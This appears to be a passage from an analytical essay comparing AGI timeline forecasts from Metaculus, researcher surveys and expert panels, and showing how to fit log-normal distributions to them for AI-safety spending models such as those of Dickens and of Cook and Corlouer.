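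Reviews sometimes mix up the definitions of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the gap of more than 69 years, but describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is Müller and Bostrom's easier standard. That definition would make the gap look less surprising than it is.

### Newer panels

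The most detailed recent expert forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

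The post's main result is a median of 2050 for the arrival of AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. To get a complete distribution, a modeller has to multiply these probabilities by 80%, which gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and puts the overall median around 2057. These results are approximate because the panel's median answers to the two questions may not be exactly consistent. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

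Panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. If experts argue about this for years after a suitable system appears, that date will be too late for a funder who cares about when the system itself arrives.

At about the same time, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2030 or a little later. The panel's figures imply a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year up to 2039, compared with about 15% a year up to late 2030 for the Metaculus quartiles. This difference is far larger than most of the wording effects, and old data explains little of it.

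Other groups' forecasts are closer to those on Metaculus. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, ran an online forecasting survey called *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median respondent expected HLMI, meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, in 2030.

### Different people and different events

The 2022 tournament that supplied alternative inputs for Cotra's model allows a fairly clean comparison between differences among forecasters and differences in the event being forecast. Participants forecast when an AI system would meet almost the same criteria as general AI on Metaculus, but with learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of assembling a model car. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The Metaculus median on the same day, 31 October 2022, was 2040. The superforecasters'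 median was 20 years later than Metaculus's even though their tests were easier, since learning a video game is less demanding than general robotics.

So the choice of forecasters alone can move the median by two decades, but the event being forecast also matters. In a survey soon after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as profoundly. The survey and tournament respondents weren't identical, but most superforecasters evidently thought a system could pass the benchmark tests long before it could replace workers.

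| Forecast | Who answered | Event | Includes physical work? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | One announced system can pass four tests | Yes, building a model car | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Volunteers in an online survey | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | No | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 |
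| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Invited AI experts | Most panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates don't follow the difficulty of the events. HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it is the most demanding of the four, since it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but its 2023 median is earlier than the 2026 panel's median for office work alone.

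### Who chooses to answer

Grace and colleagues tried to reduce selection bias. Their emails were vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's future wouldn't be the only ones to respond, and in 2023 they offered everyone $50. In 2016 they compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This comparison can't rule out a difference in opinions, which is the difference that would bias the forecasts.

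Only 7.6% of respondents in the later surveys said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This eases the concern that mostly enthusiasts responded, but it also suggests that few respondents had studied the question.

Survey forecasts depend on who is surveyed. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and all other regions combined was down to 11 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference in 2016, so there is little evidence that leading researchers know something the others don't.

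The results of smaller surveys can depend heavily on how the organiser recruits respondents. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the author emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme.

Metaculus has no list of invited people, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare participants with non-participants. People who choose to forecast AGI there are probably more excited about it than the average AI researcher and consider its arrival more plausible. It's reasonable to suspect that this biases the forecasts towards early dates, but the published figures don't show by how much.

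### Track records

AGI hasn't arrived under any of these definitions, so nobody has a score on the question that matters. The evidence comes from shorter forecasts.

Metaculus has a good general reputation, and one team in the 2022 tournament cited its solid record as a reason to defer to its AGI date. But that record comes from questions that have resolved, most of them about the next few months or years, and someone can be good at those without special insight into the 2040s. On weakly general AI, the forecasters moved too far toward early dates. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 in December 2024 and September 2027 by mid-2026. The question was still open after January 2026, though this may have more to do with its formal tests than with what AI could do.

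The researchers' long-range dates aren't always consistent. In the 2023 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input was 2050. This was three years later than their date for machines that outperform people at *every* task, which makes little sense because solving such a problem is itself a task. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This implies an earlier date, but the standard is easier to meet because substantial help is enough.

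The panel's forecasts of AI's software skills already look too cautious. In spring 2026 the experts predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

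People who expect AGI soon haven't made clearly better short-term forecasts, which weakens the case for giving their views more weight. The AI Futures Project found that its respondents' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* then split the respondents by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it after 2030 did only slightly better than those who expected it by then. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, partly because they disagree about how much effect higher scores will have outside the tests.

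## Turning published percentiles into an arrival distribution

Published forecasts usually give two or three dates, but a spending model needs a probability for every year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that fits a log-normal curve to two points supplied by the user, such as a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Users can enter percentiles from Metaculus or a survey directly. But one published forecast can produce several different curves, and the proportional differences between them are largest in the first few years.

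### Fitting a log-normal to two points

A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. It is always positive, and its distribution has a long tail of late dates. Dickens had chosen the log-normal a year earlier, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), partly for that tail, which means that the longer the world goes without AGI, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be.

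Two numbers fix the curve: μ, the logarithm of the median wait, and σ, which measures the spread. The biostatistician John D. Cook (2010), in *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles*, shows how to get both from any two percentiles. Suppose a forecast gives probability p₁ by year y₁ and p₂ by year y₂, and the wait starts in year s. Then

σ = [ln(y₂ − s) − ln(y₁ − s)] / (z₂ − z₁)

μ = ln(y₁ − s) − σz₁

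Here z is the *normal score* of a probability, or how many standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve that probability falls. It is −0.674 for 25%, 0 for 50% and 0.674 for 75%. If one of the two points is the median, μ is simply ln(median − s). The chance that AGI arrives within t years is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ turns a normal score back into a probability.

### Three curves from one forecast

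The Metaculus quartiles that Cook and Corlouer quote, from 6 October 2022, are 2030, 2040 and 2072, which are 8, 18 and 50 years after 2022. Fitting a lognormal distribution to the lower quartile and the median gives μ = ln 18, or 2.89, and σ = (ln 18 − ln 8) / 0.674, or 1.20.

Cook and Corlouer point out that the other two pairs of quartiles give different distributions, but don't work them out. The results below are new calculations from the quartiles they quote.

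| Points used | σ | Where the curve puts the remaining quartile | Chance of AGI by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 1.20 | 75% by 2062, instead of 2072 | 14% |
| 50% and 75% | 1.51 | 25% by 2028, instead of 2030 | 20% |
| 25% and 75% | 1.36 | 50% by 2042, instead of 2040 | 15% |

A log-normal distribution can match all three quartiles only if the median wait is the geometric mean of the other two. The lower and upper Metaculus quartiles were 8 and 50 years, which have a geometric mean of 20, but the median was 18. A log-normal fitted to any two of these quartiles therefore misses the third.

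Any curve with only two adjustable numbers has this problem. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found it in the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to survey answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points, and the combined forecast barely changed. That is reassuring for a survey with many respondents, most of whose answers the gamma curves fitted acceptably, but less so for a modeller who fits one curve to one set of quartiles and has no other curves to average out a bad fit.

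A fourth point can help choose between the pairs. Five days after the reading that Cook and Corlouer used, Epoch AI recorded the Metaculus forecast as 10% by 2025, 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100. The curve through the median and upper quartile gives 12%, 30%, 61% and 83% for those years, and the curve through the lower quartile and median gives 7%, 25%, 64% and 89%. So the upper pair seems to have been the better choice in this case. The test isn't clean because some values in Epoch AI's table come from a gamma curve instead of from Metaculus.

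The Metaculus quartiles come from a full curve. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, that curve can include some probability beyond the last date if the question allows it. A modeller who can get the curve doesn't need to rebuild it from two points.

### Why the first few years matter most

A funder who holds money back for a year faces the risk given by that year's hazard rate. These are the yearly rates for the three October 2022 curves, again newly calculated.

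| Year of the wait | 25% and 50% points | 50% and 75% points | 25% and 75% points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 2nd | 2.6% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 5th | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 10th | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 20th | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 40th | 2.6% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The three curves nearly agree by the fifth year, but in the first year the highest rate is three and a half times the lowest. The first-year rates matter most to a funder deciding whether to make a grant now or next year.

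All three columns start low because of the type of curve. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, points out that the hazard rate of a log-normal always starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls very slowly. In these examples the maximum comes in the seventh, third and fifth years. (Dickens's point about longer and longer waits therefore doesn't hold right at the start. In the first column, the median remaining wait dips from 18 years to about 17 before rising to 19 after ten years without AGI and 23 after twenty.)

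Cook and Corlouer admit that their log-normal gives AGI little chance of arriving in the next few years, though nothing in the Metaculus quartiles implies that the next twelve months are especially safe. They add that putting more weight on early arrival would raise the initial spending rate, but that the schedule would probably look similar after enough years.

The Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts, can be fitted to the same points. Like the log-normal, it has two adjustable numbers, and John D. Cook gives formulas for them. Fitted to the October 2022 lower quartile and median, it gives a 3.0% chance of AGI in the first year, against 0.8% for the log-normal. Fitted to the median and upper quartile, it gives 9.3%, against 2.8%. The same three published dates can therefore give a first-year chance anywhere from 0.8% to 9.3%, depending on the curve and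 the pair of dates used. The chance of AGI by 2027 varies proportionally less, from 14% to 25%.

Cook and Corlouer's own inputs have a similar problem. The 2030-median case in their main model has a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. The 2030 case in a second model from the same article has a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. With a 2022 start, the chance of AGI in the first year is about 0.1% on the first set of inputs and 4.2% on the second, so comparing the two models' results for "2030 timelines" also means comparing very different assumptions about 2023.

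The simplest remedy is to use an early percentile as one of the two points. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 90% chance within 100. A log-normal fitted to the 10% point and the median gives a 21% chance within five years, while one fitted to the median and the 90% point gives 30%. Ord's own figure is about 20%, so the early pair works much better here.

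The choice of points matters less for the newest Metaculus forecast. If the mid-2026 quartiles date from about the start of July, the waits until arrival are 1.7, 4.4 and 10.3 years. The geometric mean of the outer two is 4.2, close to the median, so a log-normal nearly fits all three. Depending on which two quartiles are fitted, the log-normal gives a 12% to 14% chance of arrival in the first year and a Weibull gives 16% to 19%. The two curves still differ by several percentage points, but both give a substantial chance of arrival in the coming year.

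### When the wait starts

The formulas also need a start year. Cook and Corlouer use 2022 as year zero in their calculations, which seems natural for a forecast made in 2022 but forces the hazard rate to zero in that year.

A modeller could instead start the wait when serious work on the technology began. Epoch AI describes a forecast by Tom Davidson that looks at how long AI research has gone without success, and considers 1956, the usual founding date of the field, as a starting point. If the wait starts in 2012, roughly when deep learning took off, the modeller needs a log-normal that gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, *given no AGI by 2022*. That curve has a σ of about 0.79. It matches the same two quartiles as the curve starting in 2022, but its chance of AGI in the year after the forecast is 3.1%, nearly four times as high, because its hazard rate has had ten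 years to rise from zero.

No start year is obviously correct. But if moving the start year back changes the first-year spending rate a lot, much of that rate came from the curve.

Rounded dates are a smaller source of error. A lower quartile of "2030" could mean any day that year, while on Metaculus "before 2030" means before 1 January 2030. If the October 2022 quartiles all fell at the end of their years, the waits would be 9, 19 and 51 years, and the chance of arrival by 2027, calculated from the lower quartile and median, would drop from 14% to 11%. Rounding matters more as the waits get shorter, so a modeller should use exact dates where Metaculus gives them.

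### Updating an old forecast

An old forecast needs the same correction as the AGI conference survey, which removes the dates that have passed and rescales the rest. Statisticians call this *conditioning*. If AGI hasn't arrived by the present time, c, then

F(t, given no AGI by c) = (F(t) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

The February 2025 Metaculus forecast, for example, had a lower quartile of 10 October 2026. If no system has qualified by that day, the first 25% of the distribution drops out and the remaining 75% must be rescaled to 100%. The chance of general AI by April 2030 then falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance by April 2038 falls from 75% to 67%. Interpolating between these dates with a log-normal puts the new median around early 2033.

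The forecasters' actual median in mid-2026 was November 2030, more than two years earlier. Conditioning accounts only for AGI not having arrived yet. The forecasters had also seen a year and a half of progress, and evidently thought it fast enough to make up for much of the lost time. A modeller should therefore use a fresh forecast if there is one, and otherwise condition an old one.

Refitting the curve can accidentally undo the correction. If five years pass without AGI, the October 2022 curve through the lower quartile and median gives a hazard rate of 4.3% for the sixth year. If the modeller instead reads a new lower quartile and median off the conditioned curve and fits a new log-normal starting in 2027, the rate for the same year is 2.3%, because the new curve's hazard rate starts from zero again. A funder who refits this way every year will always estimate that the coming year is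 safer than the years just after it.

### Combining forecasts

A funder who trusts two forecasts can mix them, with a weight w for the first:

F(t) = w × F₁(t) + (1 − w) × F₂(t)

The median of the mixture isn't generally the average of the two medians. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Tristan Cook, 2022) gives equal weight to timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. The median of the mixture is 2030, while the average of the two medians is 2033.

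The hazard rate of a mixture also falls over time, even when each forecast's rate is constant. The mid-2026 Metaculus quartiles imply a near-term rate of about 15% a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies about 1.7%. Suppose a funder gives each forecast a weight of one half and, for simplicity, treats both rates as constant. The combined rate in the first year is 8.4%. If five years pass without AGI, the Metaculus forecast looks less credible, and its weight falls from 50% to 33%. The combined rate is then 6.0%, and after ten years it is 4.2%. This funder's best plan is to spend quickly at first and slow down if AGI doesn't come.

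Epoch AI averaged probabilities when it combined formal models, because each model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right. For the judgements of people and forecasting groups, it took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts much more influence. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5% for both pairs, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first and 1.0% for the second.

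A spending model is especially exposed to this because the probabilities for the next year or two are often small. A log-normal starting today gives a probability close to zero for the next few months, and under a geometric mean of odds that one number would pull the combined probability toward zero. When Adamczewski tried the method on the survey of AI researchers, it was unusable because so many individual curves were practically at 0% or 100%. A plain average is safer unless the modeller believes the very low numbers.

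Ord suggests that a planner could reasonably mix three forecasts from 2023, by Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (an author of the *AI 2027* scenario) and Ege Erdil (a co-founder of Epoch AI). All three forecast the same event, an AI system able to replace people in 99% of the remote jobs of the time. Most published forecasts define their events differently, so mixing them without adjustment would combine different events as well as different opinions.

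### Matching the definition

The usual way to convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of another is to add a delay. For example, a funder might add a few years to the forecast for weakly general AI to get one for general AI. Metaculus has forecasts for both, so the result is easy to check.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, mid-2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
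| The same, plus 38 months | November 2029 | November 2030 | January 2033 |
| General AI, mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The 38 months are the gap between the two medians, so the middle column has to match. But the shifted forecast is far too narrow. Its middle half spans about three years instead of eight and a half. It also gives much too low a probability of general AI before 2029, which would lead a funder to spend too little now.

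A fixed delay ignores the uncertainty in the delay itself. Metaculus forecasters, for instance, give a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but the quartiles are 8 months and nearly 10 years. A better method is to draw a date at random from the first forecast, draw a delay from its own distribution, add the two, and repeat thousands of times. Late dates and long delays may be correlated, since slow progress would cause both. If so, the modeller should draw them jointly, or the arrival distribution will still be too narrow.

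Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation of labour in the 2023 survey as two wordings of one question and gives the answers equal weight. This puts the 20%, 50% and 80% points at 2048, 2073 and 2103. The original analysis of HLMI alone put the 20% and 50% points at 2031 and 2047.

For a funder in 2023, that would have cut the average hazard rate up to the 20% point from about 2.8% a year to 0.9%. Part of the cut comes from Adamczewski's use of the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. The median ignores how high the highest answers are, so a minority who expect AGI very soon have little effect on it. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. It is probably the worse choice for spending decisions, since a funder who thinks that minority has a real chance of being right should give its early dates some weight.

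## Dickens's 2021 model, set to survey medians

In August 2021, Dickens put a log-normal timeline distribution into a small Python program that calculates how much of a safety fund to spend in each decade. The program accompanies *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* The models in Dickens's 2020 essay on existential risk had mostly compared only two options, giving now or giving a century later.

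### How the model works

In Dickens's 2021 model, all donors to AI safety act as one funder with a single pool of capital. Once a decade, for two centuries, the funder decides what share of the pool to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly and the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows how much research is enough, so the model gives that amount a log-normal distribution.

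Dickens describes the objective in words. In symbols, the funder chooses a share sᵢ for each of the 20 decades to maximise

Σ pᵢ × G(Rᵢ) × ln Kᵢ₊₁

Here pᵢ is the chance that AGI arrives in decade i, Rᵢ is the total spent on research by then, and G(Rᵢ) is the chance that this is enough. Kᵢ₊₁ is the capital left at the end of the decade, and its logarithm measures how much good the leftover money does. Extinction counts as zero. Capital changes from one decade to the next by

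Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ × (1 − sᵢ) × (1 + r)¹⁰

The user supplies six inputs:

- the starting capital
- the annual investment return, r
- the median amount of research spending needed to make AGI safe
- the spread of that amount
- the median date of AGI
- the spread of that date.

The essay takes only the median date from published forecasts and doesn't state the values of the other five inputs behind its results. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) mentions generally assuming a return of 5% a year after inflation. The calculations below use that figure wherever a rate of return is required.

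### Results for three median dates

For the main run, Dickens used the median of about 2050 from AI Impacts' review of surveys. The other two runs use round numbers.

| Median AGI date | Best spending rate in the essay | Same rate as a yearly share of remaining capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% | 6.7%, then 1.0–2.2% |
| About 2050 | 3% a year at the peak | 3.5% |
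| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year | 0%, then about 1.0% |

The last column is a new conversion. Dickens converts 30% of capital per decade to 3% a year by dividing by ten. But a funder who spends 3% of remaining capital each year will have spent only 26% of the original after a decade, and would need to spend 3.5% a year to reach 30%. If Dickens divided by ten throughout, the highest rate in the essay is actually 6.7% of remaining capital a year.

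With a 5% annual return, a fund that spends 30% of its capital at the start of a decade ends the decade 14% larger, while one that spends 50% ends it 19% smaller. So of these three runs, only the one with the 10-year median clearly has the funder running down the capital.

The 3% for the 2050 median is a peak rate, and the essay doesn't give a separate rate for the 2020s. It generally advises spending nothing in a decade when AGI is very unlikely, spending about 30% per decade within a few decades of the median, and slowing down afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. Whether AGI is very unlikely in the 2020s depends on the spread. The table gives newly calculated hazard rates per decade for a 2050 median and three possible spreads (σ).

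| Decade | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2031 | 2% | 17% | 22% |
| 2031–2041 | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| 2041–2051 | 39% | 23% | 19% |
| 2051–2061 | 45% | 21% | 17% |
| 2061–2071 | 47% | 19% | 15% |

The middle column has some support from the surveys. The 2011 conference survey with a 2050 median also gave a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2150, and a log-normal starting in 2021 fits those dates with a σ of about 1.1. The right-hand column comes from an example in the essay, a 50% chance within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. (Dickens adds that this would mean a 99.995% chance by the year 5000. It is nearer 99.95%, and the published figure seems to come from using the wrong cut-off for 95%.)

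All three distributions have the same survey median, but a funder with the narrow one has little reason to hurry in the 2020s, while a funder with either of the wider ones already faces close to the highest risk. If a calibration takes only the median from the surveys, the answer to the most urgent question, how much to spend this decade, depends on the distribution's width, which the modeller sets separately.

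### Why the funder sometimes spends nothing

Spending nothing for 50 years looks reckless. If the median arrival time for AGI is 100 years, the chance that it arrives within those 50 years is 8% when σ is 0.5 and 31% when σ is 1.4. The model counts only research the funder pays for, so extinction is certain in the model if AGI arrives during that time.

A funder with little money and a distant median date for AGI does best to save, because the model's log-normal distribution for the research needed gives almost no chance that a very small amount will be enough. Suppose the funder can pay for 1% of the median amount, and the natural log of the amount needed has a standard deviation of 1. Spending the whole fund today would give about a 2-in-a-million chance of enough research. After 50 years of 5% annual growth, the fund would be more than 11 times as large, and it can eventually become large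 enough to matter. Saving through the early decades is a gamble that AGI won't arrive during them.

The case for spending early would be stronger if the model started with an existing body of research, or if the first projects were unusually useful because the first grants went to the best researchers.

### The value of leftover money

Spending never exceeds 5% a year in the three published runs, even with AGI expected in a decade, mainly because money left after AGI has value. Each dollar spent on safety raises the chance of survival but leaves survivors less to spend.

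This effect can be strong, as a new one-decade example shows. A funder has $1 billion, AGI will certainly arrive at the end of the decade, and investments earn nothing. The median amount of research needed is $100 million, with a spread of 1. If only survival mattered, the funder would spend everything, for a 98.9% chance of avoiding extinction. Under Dickens's objective, with money counted in millions of dollars, the best choice is to spend 46% and keep $540 million. This lowers the chance of survival by about five percentage points, to 93.6%.

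The answer also depends on the unit of money, which it shouldn't. The best share rises to 61% if the same funder counts in dollars and falls to zero if it counts in billions. Changing the unit adds a constant to every logarithm but leaves extinction fixed at zero, so it changes how bad extinction is compared with having less money. Counted in billions, surviving with less than $1 billion scores below extinction. A modeller could fix this only by stating explicitly how much better survival is than extinction. Until then, the 5% depends on particular inputs and is not a general ceiling.

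In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value and minimised only the chance of extinction. Under the best schedules, the funder spent a much larger share each decade. With short timelines and fairly low returns, the funder spent a little each decade and then all the rest at once, usually in or shortly before the decade of greatest risk. With long timelines or high returns, the funder always kept something back, since the only cost of spending early was the lost investment income.

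Dickens changed the objective because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety. Shorter timelines still led to faster spending after the change, which Dickens regarded as a stronger result. This is good evidence that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but much weaker evidence for how fast, since changing the objective changed the spending rate a great deal.

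William Kiely, a commenter on the essay, thought the earlier version was more reasonable. Kiely argued that if a friendly AGI can deal with all later risks, survival secures a future of astronomical value, and the funder's remaining capital only slightly affects how soon people can start settling space. Kiely concluded that an altruist should follow Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule and maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Kiely also suggested dividing the capital in advance into one fund for AI safety and another for everything else, each spent at its own rate.

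Dickens had no settled view of the world after AGI, and so replied that it wasn't obvious which objective was better. The model allowed only one use of money before AGI because this made it easier to solve.

Kiely's objection seems right for a fund that donors have already set aside for AI safety. Such a fund has no other cause to save for, so the earlier draft describes its choice better. Cook and Corlouer also maximised only the chance of success in their 2022 model. The later objective suits a donor who would spend leftover money on something else, though that donor still needs to put a value on survival.

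### Decades, instant research and a single danger

Dickens used ten-year steps because a yearly version would have had 200 variables instead of 20, too many for Python's optimisation library. Steps of that length were tolerable with a median of 2050. With a median ten years away, half of the probability falls in the first step, and the model cannot distinguish spending in year one from spending in year nine. On the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast, nearly three quarters of the probability would fall in that step.

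The capital formula also subtracts the whole decade's spending at the start, but a funder can keep money invested until each grant is due. At a 5% return, a fund paid out in ten equal yearly grants would provide about 23% more in total than the same fund spent on the first day. The model therefore overstates the cost of research that a funder would spread over the decade, though some later grants could come too late if AGI arrives early.

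The model's assumption that any amount of money can instantly become research is probably a larger problem. Under the square-root rule from the first section, $100 million buys twice as much work over four years as it does in one. In Dickens's model, it buys the same amount either way. This removes a major reason to start early, because a funder who waits can catch up with one enormous grant. If the model limited how fast the field could grow, the best schedule would probably include some spending in the decades when Dickens's has none.

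The two-century horizon matters only for long timelines. With σ at 1.1, it leaves out about 4% of the probability when the median is 2050, but 26% when the median is 100 years away.

The model also treats AGI as the only extinction risk. Dickens thought it more realistic to let the risk recur, as in Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), where humanity faces some risk of extinction every century. Dickens spent about 200 hours on such models without finding a way to calculate the best spending schedule, even approximately, whereas the single-event version took an hour to program.

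If large risks remain after AGI, preventing an AGI catastrophe is less valuable because humanity's expected future is shorter. In one of Sittler's models, a constant 1% risk per century gives humanity an expected 99 more centuries, while a 50% risk gives it only one. Leftover money would also have an important use in reducing the next risk. Both are reasons to save more money. Neither applies if a friendly AGI ends the other risks, as Kiely supposed.

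### Labour as the scarce resource

Another commenter, Alex HT, questioned whether money was the right resource to model. The movement seemed much shorter of people than money, and Open Philanthropy appeared to decide how much to spend by looking for good projects, without considering AI timelines. Alex HT wanted to know how much labour should go directly into safety research and how much into recruiting more people to do it.

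Dickens first answered that nobody can save labour for later, then agreed that recruiting works like investing, since it uses some labour now to have more in the future. Dickens also thought it more than 50% likely that funders concerned with the long-term future were spending money too slowly. A shortage of projects might make the best spending rate impossible to reach for now, but knowing it would still help funders decide how much capacity to build.

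Dickens then ran the model with labour in place of capital. This version assumes that the movement starts with 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting has a 20% annual return, and the median AGI date is 2050. In the model's best schedule, everyone recruits until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour goes into research.

That version treats researchers as used up once they have done some research. In a second run, Dickens kept them in the workforce, with 3% leaving each year as people retire or quit. The result was almost the same. All labour went to recruiting for three decades, about 30% per decade went to research from 2050 to 2080, and almost all went to recruiting after that. Dickens wasn't sure this was the right way to model it.

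The similarity is unsurprising, because recruiting at 20% has a much larger effect than everything else. When 30% of labour goes to research, keeping those researchers leaves the workforce only about 5% larger at the end of the decade. The assumed 20% return is harder to believe, because over 30 years it would turn 100 people into about 24,000 without recruits ever becoming harder to find. Since research starts only at the median date, there is also a 50% chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any research.

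## The Cook and Corlouer model of 2022

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer published a model in which a sudden burst of spending is wasteful, whereas Dickens's program lets any amount of money become research at once. Their model also runs in continuous time instead of decade-long steps, and the funder can buy influence over AI developers as well as research. Money left over after AGI has no value in the model. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%.

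The model comes with an online notebook where users can set about 40 inputs, including their own timeline distribution. Cook, a research analyst at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the code and in December 2022 published a follow-up on the losses from planning for the wrong timelines.

### Money, research and influence

One funder controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Write M for this capital, r for its yearly growth rate, x for yearly spending on research and y for yearly spending on influence. Research, R, includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the community controls. Influence, I, ranges from personal connections with AI developers to new policy. With the values that Cook chose, the yearly changes in the three stocks are

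M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The small exponents on spending produce the diminishing returns. Doubling research spending for a year buys only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling influence spending buys only 1.15 times as much new influence. Under the square-root rule from the first section, doubling spending would buy 1.41 times as much.

Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence loses 25% a year, because the developers the community has influenced may fall behind others. Influence also gets cheaper as the community gains more of it, because a good reputation makes it easier to win over the next person. The I^0.3 term represents this effect. The full model has a similar term for research, but Cook left it out of the main runs because more research could make further work either easier or harder.

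Competition makes influence more expensive over time. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It falls from 0.9 in 2017 to 0.6 in 2022, and eventually to 0.02.

(The published influence equation subtracts a negative decay rate, which would make influence grow by itself. The version above agrees with the half-life of 2.8 years that Cook and Corlouer give.)

### From preparedness to success

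Research and influence combine into a single number, *preparedness*:

S = (0.6 × R^ρ + 0.4 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ controls how well research and influence can replace each other. When ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. As ρ falls, preparedness depends more on whichever is scarcer. Cook set ρ to 0.3, on the view that AI safety is mainly a technical problem but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

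If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l is how steeply the chance rises around that level. Cook and Corlouer print this formula as 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)), without the reciprocal. That expression is always above 1, so it can't be a probability, and it falls as preparedness rises. Their simplified model has the correct form.

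The funder chooses x and y for every year to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline distribution, the log-normal fitted to two points. The discount rate d allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. It is 2% a year, so success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. Without the discount, U would be the probability that AGI goes well.

People can still use the model if they think AGI might go well, or badly, whatever anyone does. Those possibilities raise or lower the chance of success by the same amount under every schedule, so the S-curve only needs to describe the cases where the funder's work matters.

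### Where the inputs came from

| Input | Value | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1–15 billion | About 15% of the movement's estimated $32.3 billion |
| Growth of capital now | 20% a year | 5–40% | Growth of the movement's wealth since 2015 |
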